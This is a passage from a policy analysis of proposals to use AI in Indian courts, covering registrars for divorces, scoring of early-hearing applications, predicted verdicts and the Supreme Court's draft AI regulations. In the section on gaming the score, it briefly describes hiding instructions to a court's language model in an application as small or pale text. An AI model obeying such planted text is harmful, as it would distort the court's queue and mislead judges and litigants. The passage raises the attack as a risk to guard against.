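### Why a registrar might do better than AI

Bagchi's main argument for an AI court supports using a registrar at least as well. If an agreed divorce leaves nothing to decide, the remaining work is to check that the papers are complete, the dates are consistent and the two people are who they claim to be. Ordinary software can compare the dates using fixed rules, and a registrar can check the two people against their identity cards. The court could publish the rules, test them on every possible date and rerun them on old cases. The job does not need an AI system's abilities, and an AI system would make less predictable errors.

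If an agreed divorce leaves anything to decide, it is mostly whether both spouses freely agree. In Estonia a person meets with the spouses, in France each spouse must have their own lawyer, and in England no one checks that both agree any more. Justice Bagchi would need a separate argument for having an AI court make this decision.

A registrar would also satisfy more of the people who object to AI courts. Chandrachud, for example, wants a human being to decide and sign, which a registrar would do. Parliament would have to amend the marriage statutes, as it would for an AI court with no judge. India already appoints marriage officers to conduct weddings under the Special Marriage Act, so it would have an existing system to build on.

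Having a human official speak privately with each spouse in every case need not take many staff. For example, if a registrar spent 20 minutes alone with each spouse, saw people for six hours a day and worked 220 days a year, ten thousand couples would need about five registrars. Travel, missed appointments and paperwork would raise the number, perhaps to ten.

Registrars could still do the job badly. An official with a long queue may approve a divorce after asking one question. The barristers at Coram Chambers compared the scrutiny in the *Williams* case to "a rubber stamp". A local official may also know the husband's family, or take a bribe. Registrars would probably have less training and independence than judges, so they should not handle waivers or disputed settlements.

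### Why India may need more than a form

Bagchi's supporters could reply that Estonia is a poor model for India. Estonia has one marriage law and a population register that fills in most of the form. In the Ranchi case, the spouses could not agree on the year of their wedding. Indian couples also come under several marriage laws and speak many languages, and some sign under pressure. A short online form would suit a well-documented couple who can both read it easily, but it might not work for the people who most need help.

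The variety of laws is the weakest part of this reply, because a program can hold separate rules for each statute and its waiting period. The difficult points are the ones on which courts disagree, such as the waiting time for Christian couples outside Kerala, and an AI system has no authority to settle them.

Language is a better reason to use AI. A registrar in Pune will speak Marathi, but a couple who have moved there from Tamil Nadu may not. Software could explain the effects of the divorce in Tamil, record each spouse's answers and translate them for the registrar. The court would have to test the software in each language first.

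AI could also help with messy records that a fixed form can't do much with. For example, a language model can read an old wedding invitation, two spellings of a surname and an affidavit that gives the wrong month, and point out what doesn't match. Estonian courts are moving in this direction. In her presentation *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, Lauri, an adviser to the courts, described software that checks submissions before they reach a judge and collects missing information in child support cases. She wrote that "human oversight remains essential".

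The risk that one spouse has been pressured is a good reason to require more than a form for divorce, but a weak reason to let AI grant it. If an AI interview revealed that a wife was afraid, a registrar could see her alone and act on it the same day. The registrar would need the power, which French notaries lack, to refuse the divorce and send the couple to a judge when there is reason to doubt that both of them want it.

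## Handing routine procedural orders to AI

Registrars and fixed rules could also handle much of the procedural work that Bagchi wants to give to AI, and they already handle some of it in the Supreme Court.

Routine procedural orders are small orders that courts make while a case is pending, such as rulings on early-hearing applications, extensions of time and directions on affidavits. A typical direction gives one side four weeks to reply and the other side two more weeks to answer.

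A judge normally makes these orders, after hearing the other side if it objects. Requests for them can pile up, as cases do. In May 2026 the Supreme Court listed a dispute between the government of Andhra Pradesh and a mining company that had reached the court in 2010 (Supreme Court of India, 2026). The entry included a 2021 application for an early hearing. It doesn't show whether a judge had ruled on the application, but the case was still before the court five years later.

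A decision on whether to extend time can determine whether a defendant gets to file a defence. In an ordinary civil suit, the defendant has 30 days to file. The judge can extend this to 90 days for recorded reasons, and exceptionally beyond that. In a commercial suit, the limit is 120 days, and a defendant who misses it loses the right to file a defence. Software can track the 120-day limit, but before that date someone has to decide whether the defendant's excuse is good enough.

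Nobody seems to have measured how much court time these orders take. Sharma (2026), in *Justice delayed before justice begins*, writes that procedural matters make up "a considerable part of the daily board" (the day's list of cases), but gives no figure. He says years often pass before a case is ready for a judge to decide.

Some of the delays Justice Bagchi describes come from undelivered summonses and absent witnesses, which an AI system that writes orders would not fix. It could help more with the waiting between court dates. If a two-minute order has to wait six weeks for the next hearing, software that issued it the same evening would spare the parties that wait, while saving the judge only two minutes. Shorter waits are therefore a better argument for Bagchi's idea than saving judges' time.

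### How the Supreme Court orders its queue now

Under a circular of 29 November 2025, the Supreme Court lists urgent new cases within two working days after staff have checked the papers and the parties have fixed any defects. The urgent categories include bail, the death penalty, evictions and demolitions. The Supreme Court of India (2026) wrote "Listing is automatic" in a note on a list of cases for a bench that included Bagchi.

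Lawyers used to ask a judge in open court for an early date, a practice called mentioning. The court no longer allows this for the urgent categories, according to SCC Online's *Automatic listing of urgent cases*. A fixed rule therefore already does some of the work Bagchi wants to remove from judges.

People still handle requests for urgent hearings. According to Tripathi's *Registry to scrutinise urgent cases to list accordingly*, Chief Justice Surya Kant, sitting with Bagchi on a vacation bench, told lawyers to take these requests to the Registry, the court's administrative office. But an April circular described in ThePrint's *Urgent cases to be mentioned only before CJI-led bench* (2026) requires lawyers to mention "exceptionally urgent matters" before the Chief Justice himself.

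Early-hearing applications in admitted matters (cases the court has already agreed to hear in full) also go on the judges' list. A February circular from the Supreme Court of India (2026) puts them first on Mondays, Tuesdays and Fridays, followed by bail and then new cases. Separate headings further down the list cover disabled people and acid attack victims, people over 80, people below the poverty line, and legal aid cases. Anyone claiming one of these headings has to supply proof from a government authority.

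The previous list, issued 45 days earlier, had put new cases ahead of bail. Moving bail up was a choice about whose case matters more, and lawyers could see the change because the court published both lists.

### Three applications and two sets of weights

The simplest design for Bagchi's tool would give each application points for each of the factors he named and then weight them.

As an illustration, take three invented applicants. A company wants its contract claim heard, a man of 83 wants his pension, and a wife of 45 wants maintenance. Each case gets:

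- one point for every year it has waited, up to ten;
- five points if it has passed its target date, or ten if it has taken more than twice the target time;
- ten points if the applicant is over 80;
- ten points if the case involves a woman.

| Factor | Company | Pensioner | Wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years waited | 9 (9 points) | 4 (4 points) | 3 (3 points) |
| Target in years | 4 (10 points) | 3 (5 points) | 2 (5 points) |
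| Over 80 | No (0 points) | Yes (10 points) | No (0 points) |
| Involves a woman | No (0 points) | No (0 points) | Yes (10 points) |

One court might give the most weight to delay, and another to who the applicant is. The weights below follow the order of the factors above.

| Weights | Company | Pensioner | Wife | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | Company |
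| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 2.9 | 4.4 | 5.3 | Wife |

The second set of weights reverses the order of the same three cases. A smaller change can also affect the order. If the second court gave age 40% and women 30%, the pensioner would go first, with 5.4 points to the wife's 4.3.

Computing power cannot determine which weights in the score are right, so whoever sets them is making policy. Taking the decision "away from the human agency" would move it from the judge who hears the application to the people who design the score.

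That might still be an improvement. Judges also weigh delay against hardship, but they rarely say how much weight they give each, and two judges may weigh the same facts differently. A judge considering one application doesn't hear from the people whose cases would be pushed back, while software could compare every case in the queue at once.

But a score includes only the factors its designers thought of. A man of 50 with terminal cancer gets no points for age here. A language model could read his medical papers and recommend moving his case up, which would make the tool much more useful. The model would also be weighing one person's hardship against another's, as judges do now.

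### Gaming the score

Lawyers will learn which details earn a case points. If cases involving women move faster, a man suing over family land can add his mother as a co-petitioner. A family could list its oldest member first. The Supreme Court's demand for official proof would expose a false age, but it wouldn't stop a family from naming a grandmother who owns only a tiny share of the property.

The automatic listing rule is open to the same tactic, because its urgent categories include "any other matter involving urgent interim relief", meaning a temporary order that cannot wait. A lawyer can ask for such an order in almost any petition. The court could move a case back down the list when a judge finds the request groundless.

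A language model that reads applications creates further risks. Lawyers could use another model to write fifty versions of a client's hardship story and file the one that scores best. Someone might also hide instructions to the model in an application, using text too small or pale for a person to notice. Courts can remove hidden text fairly easily, but it's harder to stop people from writing persuasively.

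Faster decisions will also bring in more applications. If a request for an early hearing costs little and gets an answer within minutes, every lawyer has a reason to file one for every client. Hearing one litigant's case earlier makes others wait longer, so the average wait doesn't improve if everybody applies.

### Cases stuck at the back

Under the second set of weights, the company's case can score at most 3.0 however long it waits, with up to 1.0 for waiting and 2.0 for missing the target. A woman's case starts with 4.0 on the day she files it. If enough such cases arrive to fill the court's hearing dates, the company's case will never reach a judge.

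Removing the ten-point cap on waiting would help slowly. The company's case would gain 0.1 a year and draw level with a woman's new case after 20 years. The company may not attract much sympathy, but a 60-year-old male tenant or a small farmer disputing a boundary would be in the same position.

A court could avoid this by reserving some hearing dates, perhaps one in five, for its oldest cases regardless of score. That would also be a policy choice, since some urgent cases would wait longer. But every priority system should include some guarantee of this kind, and a pilot should report the wait for the lowest-ranked cases as well as the average wait.

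### Published rules or a learned model

The scoring rule above is published, so the pensioner could work out his own total, notice that the court had recorded his age as 38, and ask for a correction. Lawyers could also argue in public about whether 83-year-olds deserve more points.

A learned model would instead be trained on thousands of past applications and the judges' rulings, and would estimate how a judge would rule on a new one. It could pick up considerations that nobody wrote down, and lawyers would find it harder to game at first because they would not know which factors affected its estimates.

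The model would also learn habits that the courts might not want to keep. If judges had more often granted requests from well-known senior advocates, the model could favour well-drafted applications from expensive firms, even without seeing the lawyers' names. A published rule would have the same effect only if its designers explicitly gave famous lawyers an advantage, which they presumably wouldn't.

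A published rule seems clearly better for deciding who gets an early hearing. The choice is mainly about fairness between people in a queue, who need to see why someone else went first. A model could still help by extracting dates from the file and flagging unusual hardship for a person to read.

The draft Regulations support the same conclusion, since they ban unexplainable AI where a party's rights are at stake. They also ban predicting behaviour, including that of lawyers, so a model would not be allowed to estimate a case's length by guessing who will ask for adjournments.

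A simple points formula might fall outside the draft. Regulation 3(1)(m) defines AI as a system that "infers, learns, and generates decisions", which a fixed formula doesn't do. However, the definition also lists algorithms and software as examples, so a court could read it more broadly.

### Scheduling or deciding an application

A request for an early hearing fits the definitions of both an administrative and an adjudicatory function in the Supreme Court of India's draft regulations. Regulation 3(1)(b) classes "scheduling and listing of matters" as administrative, and regulation 19(1)(a) permits AI for hearing scheduling and "docket prioritisation". But regulation 3(1)(a) classes the "hearing and disposal" of applications as adjudicatory, and that includes applications for an early hearing.

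The best argument for treating the order as administrative is that it changes only a date. A case's place in the queue is arguably not a right, liability, status or obligation. Even Chandrachud would let AI help with listing cases.

But delay can itself infringe a right. The Supreme Court has treated a speedy trial as part of the constitutional right to life and liberty since 1979. If a court refuses a prisoner's request for an early appeal hearing, he may serve most of his sentence before it decides his appeal.

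In practice, whether a decision counts as adjudication or scheduling may depend on the form of the request. A choice that looks adjudicatory when a bench hears an application and rules on it would look like scheduling if the court replaced the application with a form that litigants fill in for the Registry. The November circular made this kind of change for urgent new cases.

Other procedural orders are easier to place:

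| Order | Likely side under the draft | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a lawyer that a page is missing | Administrative | The draft lists defect scrutiny |
| Listing a new bail case within two days | Administrative | A rule fixes the date |
| Setting a standard timetable for affidavits | Either | It sets dates, but the parties have to obey them |
| Hearing an admitted case early | Either | It changes a date, but a judge rules on an application |
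| Refusing more time to file a defence | Adjudicatory | It can end a party's right to defend the suit |

Much depends on whether routine procedural orders count as administrative or adjudicatory work. Regulation 8(3) lets the AI Secretariat, the office that would support each court's AI committee, certify a tool as reliable if the court uses it only for administrative work. Staff would then not have to verify each output, which is the closest the draft comes to what Bagchi wants. If the work is adjudicatory, the human-in-the-loop rule applies to every order.

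People would stay involved even in administrative work. Regulation 19 requires nominated officers to supervise the tool, and regulation 40 lets the supervising officer reject any recommendation. The ban in regulation 16(1) on replacing human decision-makers also makes no exception for administrative work. These rules are hard to reconcile with a certified tool whose rankings nobody checks. The final regulations should state whether an officer's general power to intervene is enough.

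The court would also have to tell the parties about its use of AI, because regulation 43 requires this when AI materially assists in managing their case in a way that may affect it. Administrative tools qualify for the quick approval route only if they use none of the parties' personal data, so a tool that considers a litigant's age and sex would not qualify.

The complaints procedure in Regulation 52 would not help a litigant whom a permitted tool had wrongly put at the back of the queue. Regulation 53 preserves other legal remedies, but these probably mean another application and another wait. A court using such a tool should let anyone the tool ranks low ask a judge to look at the request once.

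The safest design for extensions of time would let software grant a first short extension that nobody opposes and send every other request to a judge, so the software could never refuse one. This would favour defendants who want delay, so the court would have to limit each side to one extension granted this way. On a strict reading of the draft, a judge would still need to approve each order, but the court could get the same result without AI by changing its rules to give every party one automatic extension.

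### What Indian courts already use

Indian courts already use AI, but mostly to translate, transcribe and check documents. The government told Parliament in August 2025 that the Supreme Court used no AI in decision-making (Ministry of Law and Justice, *AI in Legal System*, 2025).

The Supreme Court's SUVAS software translates English judgments into 18 Indian languages. Committees of the Supreme Court and the high courts oversee the quality of the translations, according to the Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026). That government overview describes the tools as improving speed and accuracy but gives no measurements of either.

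SUPACE, a system meant to help judges understand the facts of a case and find precedents, has developed slowly. In August 2025 it still lacked the specialised processors it needed, and Jagran still described it as experimental in late November 2026. A newer research assistant, LegRAA, was in pilot testing in July 2026, according to IANS's *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026).

The most relevant tool for procedural work flags possible defects in new filings, such as bad formatting or missing information. Registry officials do the substantive checks. The Supreme Court developed the tool with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and gave 200 advocates access to a prototype. The tool was still a pilot in February 2026.

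The government has budgeted ₹72.1 billion for the current phase of its e-Courts project, but only ₹535.7 million of that, about 0.7%, is for future technologies including AI.

Adalat AI, a speech-to-text system made by an Indian legal technology organisation of the same name, is used much more widely. Judges in Kerala used to write down witnesses' evidence themselves or dictate it, sometimes to a typist (Pratap, 2025, *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool*). The High Court tried the system in four trial courts in Ernakulam district from February 2025 and made it compulsory across the state that November for recording witnesses' evidence. Onmanorama (2025) calls the pilot successful.

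Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025), a page for a talk, says randomised trials have shown that Adalat AI makes judges two to three times as productive. In *How AI is Fighting India's Court Backlogs*, Saxena of Adalat AI says a court can now record six to eight witness statements a day instead of two. A magistrate takes these statements during a police investigation, so the figure measures one typing-heavy task, not how many cases the court finishes.

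The research centre J-PAL is evaluating the system. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity* describes a "preliminary pilot" that randomly assigned 80 courtrooms in Odisha to use the system or not, and a larger statewide trial still to come. It reports no results, so the claim of doubled or tripled productivity deserves little weight until results are published.

Better evidence comes from Pakistan. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports a randomised trial with 1,559 judges, roughly half the country's trial judges, in 118 courts. Judges given access to AI with targeted training resolved about 6% more cases, and appeals did not increase. The judges used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if AI issued procedural orders itself.

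Kerala also has the closest equivalent to Bagchi's 24-hour court. Since November 2024, an online court in Kollam has let people file cheque dishonour cases at any hour and follow them without going to a courthouse. A human magistrate decides the cases. No one seems to have published a comparison of its speed with that of ordinary magistrates' courts.

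## Predicted verdicts in cheque, land and debt cases

Justice Bagchi proposed predictive verdicts for cheque dishonour cases, land acquisition matters and commercial suits to recover money. Kerala's online court already accepts cheque dishonour cases at any hour. If argument were to "start from there", as Bagchi put it, the judge would begin with the AI's provisional answer instead of the papers and perhaps a private first impression. The side that the forecast went against would spend its time showing why the forecast was wrong, and the other side might have little to add. That could shorten hearings if the forecasts were usually right. But lawyers would need to see the forecasts to argue from them, and Roy's report of the plan mentions only judges receiving them.

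### Why these cases look predictable

Cheque dishonour cases turn on a few narrow questions, and documents can answer most of them. Under section 138 of the Negotiable Instruments Act, 1881, the complainant has to show that:

- the accused wrote the cheque to pay a legally enforceable debt or other liability;
- the complainant presented it while it was still valid, which now means within three months;
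- the bank refused to pay because the account did not have enough money or the cheque exceeded an agreed limit;
- the complainant demanded payment in writing within 30 days of hearing from the bank;
- the accused did not pay within 15 days of receiving the demand.

The complainant then has a month to go to court. The penalty is up to two years in prison, a fine of up to twice the amount of the cheque, or both.

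Software could check most of this from the bank's memo, the postal receipt and a calendar. The debt is harder to document, but once the accused admits signing the cheque, the court presumes that it was for a debt, and the accused has to show that this is probably untrue. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Rangappa v. Sri Mohan* (2010) that the presumption covers the existence of the debt. Someone who knew only that the signature was genuine would have good reason to predict a conviction.

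The real disputes in cheque cases are mostly about the debt. A borrower may say that he signed a blank cheque as security and the lender later filled in a larger sum than he owed, or that he repaid the loan in cash and never got the cheque back. In *Basalingappa v. Mudibasappa* (2019), the Supreme Court restored an acquittal after the accused cast doubt on whether the complainant had ₹600,000 to lend. Defences like these often emerge only when the accused's lawyer cross-examines the complainant. A forecast made at final arguments, after the witnesses have testified, could take their evidence into account if the court had a good transcript.

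The law can also change faster than the training data. In July 2025 the Kerala High Court held that a cash loan of more than ₹20,000, made in breach of tax law, could not ordinarily support a cheque prosecution. The Supreme Court rejected that view two months later, so a system trained on Kerala's August judgments would have predicted such cases wrongly by October.

Land acquisition cases may be hard to predict even though the price follows a formula, because most of the argument is about which nearby sales count as similar. Under a 2013 Act, the state usually starts from the official land value or the price of similar land sold nearby, whichever is higher. In rural areas it multiplies this by a factor of between one and two. It then adds 100% because the sale is compulsory. For example, the state might rely on farm plots that sold for ₹2 million an acre, and the owner on roadside plots that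 sold for ₹5 million. With a factor of 1.5, and leaving out interest, buildings and crops, the formula gives ₹6 million and ₹15 million an acre, which widens the gap from ₹3 million to ₹9 million.

In a debt suit, a supplier has to prove the contract, the delivery and the amount owed, and normally has three years to sue. Invoices and bank statements may settle all of this unless the buyer says that the goods were defective or that the supplier owes money too. Indian commercial courts can already give judgment without a full trial if the defendant has no real prospect of success. This resembles a predicted verdict, except that a human judge makes the decision after hearing both sides.

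### From case file to forecast

The simplest method is to give a language model the case and ask for a single digit. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024), which introduced the PredEx dataset of Indian judgments, includes such a prompt, with two solved examples followed by a new case. The model answers 1 if it predicts that the appeal will succeed and 0 if it predicts that it will fail.

*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026), a newer system, first splits the record of an appeal into "decision points", each covering one legal issue, who decided it, what they decided, why and when. It then predicts the result and gives reasons in a fixed order: the issue, the rule, how the rule applies and the conclusion. *NyayaRAG* (2025), another newer system, adds retrieval, in which software looks up relevant legal material for the model to use.

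In a cheque case, a court's system might turn the scanned file into text, extract the dates, check them against section 138 and search for rulings on similar defences. The judge would then receive a prediction such as "conviction, 85%", with a page of reasons.

The percentage is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 85 of every hundred cases with this forecast end in conviction. Few developers or researchers seem to check this, even for older and simpler tools such as criminal risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in their review of AI advice to judges, in *Man and Machine*, that very few validation studies of these scores report calibration.

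The reasons also deserve some suspicion. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) prompted the model to predict the outcome first and write a rationale afterwards, so the rationale could not have led to the prediction. The Chicago law professor Eric Posner raised a similar doubt about the legal reasons AI systems give in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. People have the same doubt about judges' reasons. Written reasons still help, because a lawyer can check whether each step is correct, however it was produced.

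### Tests on Indian judgments

Nair and Anish report that Vichara beat earlier systems on two sets of Indian cases. Using GPT-4o mini, it reached an F1 score of 81.5 out of 100 on PredEx, which has more than 15,000 expert annotations, and 80.3 on a much smaller set that legal experts had annotated. F1 combines the share of successful appeals that a system finds with the share of its predicted successes that are correct. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so current models would probably do better.

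The smaller set, from the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC), had 56 cases as published in 2021, of which 29 succeeded. A program that always predicted success would be right 52% of the time. Its F1 score would be 68 if researchers counted only the successes, or 34 if they averaged the scores for both outcomes. Vichara's F1 score is therefore higher by about 12 points or about 46, depending on the method. With so few cases, each prediction changes accuracy by nearly two percentage points.

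Always guessing the most common verdict is much more accurate when most cases end the same way, as cheque trials might. For illustration, the second row of this table uses an assumed conviction rate of 80% in contested cases.

| Share of cases with the commoner outcome | Accuracy of always guessing it | F1 for that outcome | Average F1 for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67 | 33 |
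| 80% | 80% | 89 | 44 |

A program that predicted a conviction every time would be 80% accurate in that court, and its supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. A court should ask how many of the acquittals a program predicted, because those are the cases where a forecast could give the judge new information.

Nobody seems to have published separate prediction results for cheque trials, land compensation cases and debt suits. The existing tests mostly use appeals, where the court works from a finished record and a lower court's ruling, but a magistrate in a cheque trial has to decide whether a witness really lent the money. Many cheque cases also end in a settlement, so the ones that reach judgment may be unusually hard to predict.

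ILDC is now mainly of historical interest. It contained about 35,000 Supreme Court cases, and its creators' best model predicted 78% of outcomes correctly, compared with 94% for legal experts. But it has a problem that later datasets share. Its texts are published judgments with the final decision removed, and a judge writes the rest of a judgment already knowing who won. The summary of the facts may dwell on the loser's missing receipts, or mention that his lawyer "had no answer" to a question. A model can therefore learn to recognise the tone of a losing case without learning any law. The experts' 94% may be inflated for the same reason.

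*TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* tries to deal with this by predicting from the facts alone. That removes the judge's reasoning, but the judge still chose which facts to include. A language model may also have seen the real result during training, because Indian judgments are online. The forecasts Bagchi wants would have neither advantage, because they would have to be made from the parties' own papers and evidence before anyone had decided the case.

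Knowledge of Indian law is probably a smaller obstacle. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) found that leading models consistently passed the objective parts of top Indian legal exams and often matched the best candidates. Lawyers also graded long answers from the exam for Supreme Court advocates-on-record without knowing who had written them, and no model beat the top human. The researchers work at Adalat AI, which makes software for courts, and the models they tested are over a year old.

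Consistency may be a bigger problem. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), changing the format of a question about a legal text's meaning could lead a model to a completely different conclusion. The tests were in English and about American disputes. A court could guard against this fairly easily by asking for each forecast several times in different words and discarding any that changed.

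### Language models against human judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had GPT-4o decide a case itself, repeating an experiment previously run with 31 US federal judges. The experiment was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

The judges responded to sympathy and largely ignored precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and largely ignored sympathy, as had law students who took the same test. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like the judges, including by telling it to consider sympathy. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that an AI model wrote and they edited, they report that its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

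Only about eight of the 31 judges read each of the four versions, so the comparison rests on a small human sample. A later experiment about which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute had a similar result. Human judges were inconsistent and made some mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error, according to the University of Chicago Law School. An "error" here means a departure from the written rule. When the law sets a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using discretion that the law allows.

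In a much larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against the justice of the case. The models mostly did as they were told, largely ignoring justice when instructed to follow the law and disregarding the law when instructed to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

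Two sentencing studies found similar consistency. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence, and the models' sentences differed from one another much less than the judges' did. *Comparing AI and Human judges* reports a strong correlation between the sentences that models predicted and those that courts imposed. However, predictions can correlate strongly with the courts' sentences and still be wrong, because a model that added a year to every sentence would still correlate perfectly.

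Lawyers disagree about whether strict rule-following is a strength in a judge. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, *Judge AI* found that GPT-4o is a competent judge that applies precedent correctly. Posner, who asked his lecture audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?", sees the same behaviour as a possible weakness.

Most people would want section 138's 30-day limit on demanding payment applied strictly. Strictness is less welcome when a complainant files late because he was in hospital, since the court may excuse a late complaint for good cause. It is also less welcome in choosing a fine, which can range from very little to twice the value of the cheque. Posner and Saran doubt that there are many cases in which applying the rules is enough, though cheque cases look like an example.

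For Bagchi's purpose, a predictive verdict is supposed to forecast what a human judge will do, not what the model itself would decide. A model that is stricter than judges will forecast too many defeats for people whom judges tend to treat leniently. Katz and Zamir found that asking models to predict judges' decisions instead of making their own made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. A judge who relied on such forecasts might gradually become stricter without intending to.

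The quality of the lawyers could also distort the forecasts. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how far advocacy moves a model's decision by having one model write a party's arguments and another decide the case after reading them. This matters in debt suits, where a bank's papers are likely to be better than a shopkeeper's. Human judges face the same imbalance, but they can question the shopkeeper.

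### How a forecast affects the judge

Even a meaningless number can influence a criminal sentence, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts a 2006 experiment in which legal professionals threw loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who threw a nine chose about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who threw a three. Anchoring is a particular concern in land cases, where the forecast itself would be a number.

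An AI forecast, unlike a roll of dice, contains information, so some influence is desirable. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain, none of them recruited as judges, to assess guilt in three fictional criminal cases. A supposed AI system gave the right answer in two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half the participants gave their own judgement first, and the others saw the AI's assessment first.

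| | Judged before seeing the AI | Judged after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Correct in both cases when the AI was right | 35% | 63% |

Good advice helped about as much as bad advice hurt. Bagchi's plan resembles the situation in the right-hand column, because the judge would have the forecast from the start.

Judges could be made to write down a provisional view before they open the forecast, but judging first did not help much in this experiment. Among people who judged first and then saw the wrong assessment, 43% gave a correct final answer, compared with 34% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 people simply accepted the error, while 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. Agudo and colleagues cite an American experiment in which judging first produced the most accurate results, so the remedy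 may still be worth trying.

They then ran a second experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence. The AI's wrong advice influenced people even though the evidence was easy to read. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who saw the AI's advice before giving a rating put the defendant's guilt at 28 out of 100, compared with 18 for those who had not yet seen it.

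Working judges seem harder to influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI advice has had "at most modest effects" on decisions about bail and sentencing. They cite the first randomised trial of such advice in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges agreed with the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates were no different from those of judges without it. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over the years. Their review found no sign that judges used these systems as a shortcut.

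Other evidence is less reassuring. Officials in Catalonia who use a tool to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to Agudo and colleagues, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions in which judges gave markedly less jail time when the software recommended an alternative. The advice may have been good, but it changed their decisions.

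None of these tools does what Bagchi proposes. A risk score covers one question among several, such as whether a defendant will return to court, and the judge still has to weigh the rest. Because a predictive verdict covers the whole case, it may influence the judge more, especially a magistrate with a long list of similar files.

A fairly accurate forecast can still make a good judge worse. Suppose a judge would decide 900 of 1,000 cases correctly without help, a forecast is right in 800, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 260 cases, with the judge right in 180 and the forecast right in 80. If the judge gives way in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, this corrects 20 mistakes and adds 45 new ones. To benefit from the forecast, the judge has to know when to give way. Some do, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which a minority of judges improved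 on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding it. Most of the others made decisions that were worse than the algorithm's, or no better, when they overrode it.

Public opinion would not necessarily reveal that a judge was only signing what the forecast suggested. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Overall, they thought a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation was as fair as a human deciding alone, even when the review was minimal.

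### Invented precedents

A predicted verdict that comes with reasons will cite cases, and some of those cases may not exist. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) compared AI models with a junior lawyer on Indian legal tasks. The models often matched or beat the lawyer at drafting and spotting issues, but they frequently made things up when doing specialised research. Newer models have improved a great deal, yet Indian courts were still dealing with invented precedents in November 2026.

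Two days before Bagchi's speech in Madhya Pradesh, Pahwa (2026) reported in *MP High Court Pulls Up State For Citing Fake, AI-Generated Judgment* that the state government had cited a non-existent judgment in its reply to a petition. The Madhya Pradesh High Court said it expected the government's law office to check such citations. Jagran reports that the judge, Vivek Kumar Singh, suspected someone had used AI tools without verification and said that arguing from imaginary rulings amounts to misleading the court. At the Jabalpur conclave itself, Chief Justice Kogje warned of fabricated precedents, according to Pratap and Nath.

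The courts' own mistakes matter more for predictive verdicts, because the judge would be the one reading the prediction. In March, the Supreme Court flagged as possible misconduct a trial court's use of allegedly fake precedents in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, a property dispute from Andhra Pradesh. In the Jammu and Kashmir Bank case, the bank said that the fake precedents came from the tribunal itself.

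That second case shows the risk in "start from there". If a tribunal relies on precedents it found itself and does not show them to the parties, no one has a reason to look them up. If lawyers see a forecast's citations in advance, they can check them in minutes, and the side predicted to lose has a strong incentive to do so.

Software can catch invented citations by looking each one up in an official database. It is less reliable at spotting a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for, so someone has to read the case. Training may also help. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) found that, in the Pakistani trial of an AI assistant for judges, those with training tailored to the tool used it less for open-ended legal questions, where invented answers are more likely, and more for tasks such as improving and summarising text. The trial did not test predicted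 verdicts.

### A ban or disclosure to both sides

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* would stop Bagchi's plan. Under a proviso to regulation 16(1), AI tools assisting in court processes "shall not be deployed for dispute-outcome prediction". There is no exception for simple cases or for forecasts that the judge is free to ignore.

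The ban is not on regulation 20's list of absolute prohibitions, so a Chief Justice could perhaps relax it under regulation 56 for a particular court or tool. Regulation 20 would still bar the system from determining the credibility of witnesses, so it could not assess whether a lender was telling the truth about a cash loan, which may be the only issue in dispute. The regulation also forbids any use of AI that may compromise the independence of judicial decision-making, and a litigant could argue that giving the judge a forecast does so.

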